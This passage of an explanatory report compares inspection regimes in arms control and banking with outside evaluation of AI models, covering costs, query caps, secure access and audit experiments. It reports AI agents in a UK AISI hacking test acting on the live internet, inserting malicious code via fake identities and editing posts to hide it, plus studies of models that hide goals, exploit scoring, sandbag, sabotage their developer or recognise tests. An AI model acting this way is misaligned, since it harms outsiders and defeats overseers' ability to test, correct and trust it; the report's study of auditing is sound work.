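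Relying on more surprise visits would be difficult. The operator could say that a unit was closed for maintenance, which happens often and for good reasons, and visiting the hall each time to check would burden both sides. Goldston and colleagues would rather install sealed instruments that continuously measure the gas in the pipes, and send inspectors when something looks wrong. Operators might welcome this, because they could ship finished cylinders without waiting for an inspector. But the instruments would need an extremely low false-alarm rate, and some of those proposed rely on data from the operator's own scales. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also concluded that safeguards at these plants needed strengthening to detect highly enriched uranium with adequate probability.

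### An unlimited right that nobody uses

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention sets no annual quota on these inspections. Its Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

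The accused state learns which site is involved at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. Once they arrive, it has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary lies, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. Inspectors might therefore not get inside until 108 hours after they arrive in the country, or five days after the warning. To limit what can be removed in that time, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives, and the inspectors can check the traffic once they reach the perimeter. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

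No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has accused several members of violating the convention, and after the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 countries instead sent Russia formal questions under a milder procedure in the same article.

One likely reason is that a challenge is a public accusation, which invites a counter-challenge. The accuser may also have to reveal what its spies know. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because five days was long enough to remove the evidence, the accused state can claim that the inspectors cleared it. The United States further weakened the procedure with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention allows no such refusal.

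New START avoided this problem by giving American inspectors a quota of 18 visits to Russia, which they could use without alleging a violation. A quota can guarantee visits as well as limit them, and inspectors may get more from a modest number of visits that both sides regard as normal than from an unlimited right to inspect that requires an accusation each time.

### Covering the object and letting the inspector in

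Under the chemical convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is not part of a weapons programme, for example by lifting part of a shroud.

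The additional protocol for nuclear safeguards also uses the term "managed access". A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, but the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from giving credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material. The covers on New START's warheads worked in the same way. Under all three treaties, a state can hide a secret object while the visit goes ahead.

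Masking works when inspectors have a narrow question they can answer without seeing what is covered, such as how many warheads are present or whether a sample contains sarin. They can still miss a violation that the question doesn't cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists did not include Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after Russian agents used one in Salisbury, England. Before then, a laboratory making some of them could have restricted the analysis to listed chemicals and passed the inspection.

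### Violations that nobody counted

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Routine inspections gave access only to agreed points where declared material was present, so inspectors could do their job correctly and still miss the programme. The programme's discovery led to the additional protocol, which provides for complementary access.

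Iraq's clean record shows why it is hard to tell how well any of these limits work. A study of restaurants can compare announced with surprise visits because both turn up violations. Treaty bodies can count their visits but not the violations they missed, and there is no comparable group of uninspected states. The results of the 328 New START inspections could mean that neither side meant to cheat, that the inspections deterred both, or that any cheating was too slight to detect by checking one missile per visit. The absence of challenge inspections is even less informative. Syria and Russia used chemical weapons although both belong to the convention, and the evidence came from victims, field investigations and intelligence.

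For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

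## What inspection costs the inspected

Banks and AI companies both cite cost when they ask for fewer inspections. Banking has the best figures, because supervisors publish what they charge and several groups survey bankers. But most of the surveys measure the cost of obeying all the rules, and inspections are only part of that.

### Fees and hours

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can make a firm pay for an independent review of its conduct. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. These are actual bills, and a regulator has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. But the FCA orders reviews at firms it has concerns about, so they probably cost more than a typical inspection. The bills also exclude the time the firm's own staff spend on the review.

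US national banks pay a fee to their supervisor, the OCC, twice a year. The fee depends on a bank's assets and condition, not on the number of visits, according to the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*. A bank rated 3 pays a 50% surcharge, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays double. A sound bank that moves from a 12-month to an 18-month examination cycle therefore pays the same fee and saves only its staff's time and effort. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) cites savings in time and resources as a reason for the longer cycle.

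From January 2027, the OCC will charge $131 an hour for special examinations to recover their cost. At that rate, five examiners working full time for two weeks would cost a bank $52,400.

The hours supervisors spend on a bank are a rough guide to how much work they create for it. Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), by economists with access to Federal Reserve work records, reports that a bank twice the size of another gets 62% more hours. At that rate, a bank ten times as large would get about five times the hours, so the smaller bank would get about twice as many hours per dollar of assets. The same economists' peer-reviewed study, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022), also found large economies of scale in supervision.

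### What bankers report

*Too Small to Scale*, by Siems and Ross, uses ten years of surveys by CSBS, an association of state bank supervisors that favours lighter rules for small banks. The smallest quarter of community banks attributed 11% to 15.5% of their payroll to compliance, compared with 6% to 10% for the largest quarter. The smallest banks also attributed roughly 50% to 64% of their consulting costs to compliance, compared with roughly 19% to 30% for the largest.

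The gap in payroll costs appeared every year, which is good evidence that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. It is weaker support for examining banks less often, which Siems and Ross suggest as one form of relief, because the bankers were estimating the cost of all compliance, including work they would have to do even without examinations.

Bankers' complaints about regulation are an even poorer measure of what it costs. In 2025, regulation fell from first to sixth among community bankers' external worries as the political climate changed, according to CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025). Yet in that year's survey they attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs to compliance (CSBS, 2025).

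The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which lobbies for large banks, told regulators that senior managers at its member banks spent 42% of their time on compliance, and boards 44%. Its survey counted "examiner mandates and recommendations" together with every other kind of compliance, so the figures don't separate time spent with examiners from time spent on, say, new capital rules. The banks that answered also wanted lighter supervision.

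The Bank Policy Institute reports that one of its members, M&T Bank, received over 1,200 requests for information and supplied more than 225,000 pages before a set of examinations. The visits brought another 2,500 requests, many of them repeats, and 100,000 more pages. M&T therefore supplied more than two-thirds of the pages before the examiners arrived, and a cap on days on site would not have reduced that number.

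The Bank Policy Institute asked the agencies to combine their cybersecurity examinations, reuse each other's findings and send banks the examination schedule a year ahead. Sharing findings would save work and probably hide very little from examiners. A year's notice would help banks plan their staffing, but it would also give careless banks a year to prepare.

These figures count costs without subtracting what the inspected party gains. Rezende and Wu found that banks examined more often made higher profits the following year, because they lost less on bad loans. The best evidence on disruption is the Californian trial of random workplace inspections, which found no detectable loss of jobs. If inspections had seriously disrupted those businesses, some sign of it should have appeared.

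### What an evaluation costs an AI company

AI companies have published much less about what inspection costs them. The cost of computing power is the easiest to estimate. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 3,000 tasks, enough for a 95% chance of catching misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, and each task uses 5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the bill is $30,000. Some evaluators use far more, and METR overlooked a $600,000 bill that a thief ran up on its account. Even $600,000 is less than a quarter of the price of an average FCA review.

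Staff time is harder to estimate, because much of it goes on security. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort their recommended precautions into 21 groups, with the developer solely responsible for eight and sharing the other 13 with the evaluator. The developer's staff therefore have to help vet evaluators, negotiate contracts, review session logs and close old accounts. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and had Google's support. Staff of AI companies also took part in its workshops, so it is a good guide to developers' worries but not an independent estimate of the risk.

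How long an evaluation delays a release depends partly on the company's choices. An evaluation of 20 working days delays the release by four weeks if the company waits for the evaluators to finish before doing anything else. If the evaluators work during the last stages of training, the evaluation need not delay the release at all, but they may test an outdated version.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much delay a company can tolerate. It paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Several training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, according to *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* (Outlook Business). These pauses resulted from a failure in OpenAI's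 own testing, not from an outside inspection. Still, a company that can stop part of its training for two weeks could probably wait two weeks for an evaluator, unless a rival was about to launch.

There is little evidence that inspections lead to stolen secrets. Hurel and colleagues admit that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that their real examples need not involve evaluators. One example is a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, and another is a contractor that left guidance for training Anthropic's models in an open folder. The example closest to an evaluation is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had given the researchers the files themselves, which structured access is designed to avoid.

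### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone who never sees a model's weights can still send the model many varied questions and use the answers to train another model to respond in the same way. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

The early research was about much simpler models. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone could copy an entire model by querying a commercial prediction service. For some models, each answer came with a confidence score that gave one equation in the model's unknown weights. With as many equations as weights, an attacker could solve for all of them, so copying a model with 100 weights took only about 100 queries.

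This method does not work on large language models, which have billions of weights. But in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer, though not the others, of some of OpenAI's smaller commercial models for less than $20. They used numerical data on next-token probabilities, and companies have since restricted access to that data.

Companies now worry more about distillation from ordinary text. In 2023 a Stanford team trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model for under $500. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. This allegation comes from a competitor and concerns misuse of a commercial service, not an evaluation.

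Chains of thought make the problem harder because they show how a model reached its answer. Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in a deeper category of access than the final answer. An evaluator looking for deception may badly need this text, but it would also be valuable to someone trying to copy the model.

A rate limit slows copying, but one strict enough to stop a copier can also prevent a search for rare misbehaviour. At 1,000 queries a day, it would take 52 days to collect as many examples as the Stanford team used. An evaluator who needed 3,000 queries would finish in three days, but one looking for misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks needs about 300,000 queries, which would take 300 days.

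The case for a strict limit is much weaker once the model is on sale. A copier can open many customer accounts, so slowing down one vetted evaluator protects very little. Before release, evaluators may be the only outsiders with access, so limiting their queries does more to protect the company. Hurel and colleagues also suggest reviewing the pattern of queries and forbidding evaluators by contract to collect answers for distillation. These measures are better suited to an evaluator with a good reason to send many queries.

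### Examining the model without taking it away

A company can reduce the risk of a leak by controlling where the evaluator works. In a no-export environment, the evaluator can run tests and read the results but can't copy files out. The evaluator's program can also run on the model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the rest of the machine. The program then sends back only its results.

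In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any process on a model indirectly without copying its weights. For example, an evaluator could measure which internal features become active when the model gives a false answer. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. OpenAI has since let outside investigators work on site, so it is at least possible for a small team.

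Some of these protections also limit what the evaluator can find. Hurel and colleagues recommend interfaces designed for one defined task, which stop an evaluator from seeing trade secrets but also from investigating unexpected findings. They also recommend logging and reviewing sessions. Logs can expose theft, but they also show the company exactly which questions the evaluator asked, and the company could train its next model on those questions. A third party could hold the logs and release them only if there were signs of misuse.

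Shared vetting would save work without hiding anything from inspectors. At present each company makes its own arrangements, and Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for access. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, accredit evaluators. One background check and one security assessment could then serve several companies. But a thief who broke into an accredited evaluator might get into several companies at once, so accounts would still need to expire automatically after each evaluation, a measure that might have shortened the three-week theft from METR.

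### When the test does the damage

An AI evaluation can also harm people who have no part in it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. To find out the most they could do, it also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

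In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the runs with that model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

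The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert on July 28. The alert came from general network security, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs without this mistake.

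When AISI published the report, it could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attacked the software project.

Another evaluator, Irregular, had an accident the same month. The company, which tests models' hacking skills, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The made-up name of one target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, according to OpenAI (2026). A model Meta was developing also hacked an outside system after an independent tester's configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the website of US Representative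 Ted Lieu.

On August 4 OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside cybersecurity tests. The review would cover which tests count as high-risk, when evaluators may use the internet or lowered safeguards, how they must isolate and monitor the models, and when they must stop. OpenAI also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The plan did not include finished rules.

Isolation and live monitoring protect outsiders and barely limit the evaluator. Restricting internet access or the use of lowered safeguards does limit what the evaluator can learn. For example, a test with every filter on may show how well the filters work but not what the model can do without them. AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. These changes are sensible, but the company whose model is being tested should not alone decide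 how demanding the test is.

Capping the number of runs would be a poor way to make testing safer. AISI found the malicious code change in one of 122 runs, and a random sample of ten would have missed it about 92% of the time. Fewer runs would have exposed fewer strangers to the agents, but AISI would probably not have learned that the model could behave this way.

### Which costs a quota would save

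A quota saves only the costs that grow with the number of visits.

| Cost to an AI company | What makes it grow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and supervising evaluators | Each visit | Good for banks, little for AI companies |
| Computing power | Number and length of test runs | Easy to estimate from prices |
| Secure rooms, interfaces and vetting | Mostly paid once, then upkeep | Designs exist, but few prices |
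| Delay | Each release that waits for a result | More claimed than shown |
| Copying through queries | Total answers collected | Shown in research, alleged against competitors |
| Theft of weights or secrets | Number of people and systems with access | Shown for leaked files and insiders, not for controlled evaluations |
| Accidents during tests | Number of risky runs | Shown in 2026 |

Companies that have already invested in secure access have less to gain from a quota and can offer more visits cheaply. Suppose a secure room costs $900,000 a year to maintain and each visit adds $100,000. Four visits a year then cost $1.3 million and one costs $1 million, so cutting the quota from four to one removes three-quarters of the inspections but saves only 23% of the money. If the company had no secure room and each visit cost $325,000 in staff time, the same cut would save 75%.

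The risk of theft depends more on who has access than on how often they come. A second visit by the same vetted team, using accounts that expire afterwards, adds less risk than a first visit by a new team, so companies have a legitimate reason to prefer familiar evaluators. Restaurant inspectors, however, found more violations when they were new to a place, so always inviting the same team may save a company money but weaken the inspection.

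## Experiments on how much access an AI audit needs

Whatever a query cap does to prevent copying, it also limits how rare a misbehaviour an evaluator can expect to find. The chance that *n* independent queries all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the fraction in which the model misbehaves. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

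*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is where the figure of 300,000 queries for a one in 100,000 behaviour comes from. At 10,000 a day, they take 30 days. If the model's customers send it a million queries a day, it will misbehave about 300 times in those 30 days.

The evaluator also has to find the misbehaviour, probably by using a program, and can expect only about three real cases in 300,000 answers. If the program wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, a person has to pick out the three real cases from about 300 false alarms, which takes a day or two of reading. If it wrongly flags one in 20, there are about 15,000 false alarms.

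The queries also have to be varied. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always triggers the misbehaviour and the rest never do. An evaluator who sends 1,000 different prompts 300 times each uses all 300,000 queries but has only about a 1% chance of including a trigger.

### Searching and forecasting

An evaluator who can guess what provokes the behaviour needs far fewer queries. If well-chosen prompts raise its rate from one in 100,000 to one in 100, 300 queries are enough.

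Black-box tests can miss a hidden loyalty unless auditors guess fairly precisely what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models trained to favour one particular party in certain circumstances. Five standard black-box techniques never exposed the loyalty when auditors did not know which party the model favoured, even if they knew the circumstances that triggered it. The test was small, with only 30 answers per technique from each model at each level of auditor knowledge. Automated audits that held longer conversations with the models also could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary ones.

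Forecasting is another way to save queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each query was to produce misbehaviour, rather than only whether it did. That probability can be well above zero even if the answer was harmless. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these top probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

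Suppose that, of an evaluator's 1,000 queries, the tenth worst has a one in 100 million chance of causing misbehaviour and the worst has a one in 10,000 chance. It takes about 100 queries to find one as bad as the first and 1,000 to find one as bad as the second, so a tenfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will halve the zeros again, so it would forecast a worst query with a one in 100 chance among 10,000 queries, and one in 10 among 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values, after a transformation that makes the pattern straight.

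The experiments tested risk forecasts on several Claude models, using queries that sought harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

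The same method forecast how often different instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases where an evaluator most needs a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

The saving depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Asking a question a few hundred times is not enough to measure a one in 100 million chance, so Jones and colleagues mostly read such values from the model's next-token probabilities, which takes one pass through the model per query. Without those probabilities, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query, so 1,000 queries would take 100,000 answers. That is still fewer than 300,000, but the evaluator gets an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of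 ten instead of an example of the misbehaviour.

Forecasts also require test queries that resemble those the model will get in use, and an evaluator who knows which behaviour to measure. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size. Forecasting therefore works better as a complement to a targeted search than as a replacement for one. A search can find the behaviour with prompts unlike any in the sample, but it can also miss the behaviour entirely or find a case too contrived for any customer to encounter.

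### Trading access for queries

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured these trade-offs more systematically in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, that gave a verdict based on whatever it was allowed to see. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

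| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Shallowest access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
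| Deepest access | Three hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Six hidden layers |
| Queries | 4 to 100 | 1 to 1,400 | 100 to 3,000 |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A hidden layer is one of the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. Between the shallowest and deepest levels of access, the probe also received a numerical score, either the model's confidence in its prediction or, for language models, a summary of the probabilities of the words in the reply.

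In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error of the larger probes by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them gains little from access to the model's internals.

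The manipulation task gave the opposite result. In it, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. For this task and the next, Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the confidence score raised the average by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, so even deep access left many dishonest answers undetected in an average run. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

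The results for lies are the most relevant to current AI systems. Each language model labeled simple statements as true or false, under an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC across the four models.

| What the auditor sees | 100 queries | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
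|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Goyal and colleagues use level curves, which connect combinations of resources that give the same result, to show when one resource can replace another. For example, an auditor who saw word probabilities did as well with 300 queries as one who saw only the replies did with 560, and 560 queries with the probabilities matched 1,800 without them. A company that refuses to reveal word probabilities could therefore make up for it by allowing two or three times as many queries.

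More queries did not make up for lacking the first hidden layer. On average, 100 queries with that layer beat 3,000 without it. Once the auditor had one layer, five more added about 0.01 or 0.02. With 3,000 queries, a probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035. Auditors therefore have a good reason to ask for one layer, but a much weaker reason to ask for all of them.

How far extra queries could make up for shallower access also varied between models. For Mistral's model, 3,000 queries with word probabilities did as well as 180 with a hidden layer. For Qwen's, the probe scored 0.98 with 100 queries and one hidden layer, but never above 0.88 without the layer. A rule that fixed the depth of access after tests on one model could easily be wrong for another.

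All of these scores are for the kind of lies the probe was trained on. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question, the average score with the most access and data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probe performed at roughly chance on Llama's and Mistral's lies in one multiple-choice test. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 3,000 lowered the scores of probes with access to hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028 on average on new kinds of lies, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the training examples.

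The experiment leaves out much of what a real auditor does. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and the probes learned from more than 1,000 similar models whose true answers Goyal and colleagues already knew. An auditor of one bank's lending model has no such collection. If approval rates are near 50%, comparing them directly takes about 10,000 queries to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.01.

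The probe also could not choose its next question based on the last answer, retrain the model or read the company's documents. A better auditor might have done more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what is achievable. The published level curves use the best of the 64 runs at each point, which makes every combination look better than its average run, so the averages in the table are a safer guide.

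### Teams looking for a hidden goal

People can follow up a clue in ways a probe can't. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then tried to work out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those teams found the hidden goal using access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send queries.

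Only one team was restricted to queries, so its failure could reflect skill or luck. Later work makes luck less likely. Anthropic rebuilt the game's model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, and black-box attempts to expose the new version also failed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the original game with a full set of tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, often losing because it fixed on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning, so the results do not show that access to internals alone is enough. Anthropic had also developed the agents on the same game, which may have raised their score.

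Auditors did worse in a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose in some tests. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals, but classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

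Retraining was nonetheless the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that the model had been hiding it. The internal probes caught deception in one model, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the opposing team had added. That team had trained its models to fool the auditors, so sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to find. Two games with ten models in all are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

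Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

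With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best results, 52% to 58%, came from black-box tools in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the model under audit. Without the second AI, the same tools did no better than chat. The improvement came from the variety of prompts, so a tight cap on queries would remove it. These tools don't need access to the model's internals, but the best one needs an interface that accepts raw text, not only chat messages.

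White-box tools raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those with the strongest training against confession. In one case, chat exposed a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks the model's activations into recognisable concepts exposed it in 8 runs, and two of the black-box tools each exposed it in 15. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

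This does not necessarily contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that seeing inside the model was decisive. Their probe had labelled examples of what it was looking for, whereas the agent had to work out what was wrong from scratch. The agent often failed to use good evidence it had found, and it sometimes followed false leads. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did so. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools.

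*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the value of white-box tools depended on the fault. In models with a planted racial bias, all three tools tested helped an agent that already had black-box access. When the bias was about age, one of them, which alters the model's activations as it runs, reduced the agent's success rate by 0.21.

More time does not guarantee a better result either. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher correctly sorted five models in under two hours, while the British team spent 240 person-hours on its five. Three of the researcher's models were versions of an Anthropic model trained to sabotage the company, and two were harmless. The task was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from audits. An automated auditor had also prepared about 2,100 test conversations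 beforehand.

On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of the three. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An access agreement that allowed millions of queries but only two hours to read the answers could easily waste most of the queries.

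### When the model recognises the test

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but a model that detects the test has in effect been given notice of the inspection.

By 2025 there was good evidence that some models could tell when they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, shown transcripts, correctly identified tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models. In each, a simple probe could use the model's activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

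That is well above chance but far from perfect, and it doesn't show that the models acted on the difference. Test prompts often differ from real ones in style and subject, so a probe could separate the two even in a model with no concept of a test. What models write is more direct evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment despite having access to the model, because it mentioned being tested so frequently that the results would have been unreliable.

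Comparisons between models are less reliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers measure models' ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers usually show a model a mixture of transcripts from both and ask which is which. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the results, enough to change which models ranked highest. Prompts that worked well on one model could also do hardly better than chance on another, so a low score may only reflect a poorly worded prompt.

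Running more queries is a poor way to catch a model that can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of test queries and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves on a fraction *p* of the rest. The evaluator then needs about 3/[*p*(1 − *r*)] queries for a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour. For a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 queries if the model recognises no tests and 3 million if it recognises nine in ten. At 10,000 queries a day, 3 million would take 300 days. No number of queries is enough if the model recognises every test.

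Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the model has an independent chance of recognizing the test on each query. A model that recognizes one artificial scenario as a test will probably recognize a thousand variations on it. Extra queries then measure more precisely how the model behaves when it detects a test, and the larger sample may give the evaluator false confidence.

Deeper access can help if it shows why a model behaved well. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a supposed Anthropic employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. It refused, and an evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted that in its favour. But its reasoning text mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that refusing in a test might earn it more freedom later. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to recognise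 tests and hide their intentions, which they list as future work.

Evaluators can also make their tests harder to recognise. Li and colleagues' benchmark measures how easily models identify a particular test, so an evaluator with a fixed number of queries can check this before using them on the test.

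## Rules, proposals and practice for outside access to AI models

An evaluator who wants more queries, deeper access to the model or another two weeks must negotiate with the company or rely on a law that compels it to provide them. Researchers have proposed terms for these arrangements since about 2022, and laws now cover some of them.

### From controlled release to controlled inspection

Structured access began as a way of releasing models to customers. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane argued that a developer could run a potentially dangerous model on its own computers and let people use it through an interface that blocked dangerous uses, instead of publishing the model's weights or keeping it secret. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside researchers in 2023. They asked researchers what access they needed, and recommended a research interface that would offer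 more access than ordinary customers get.

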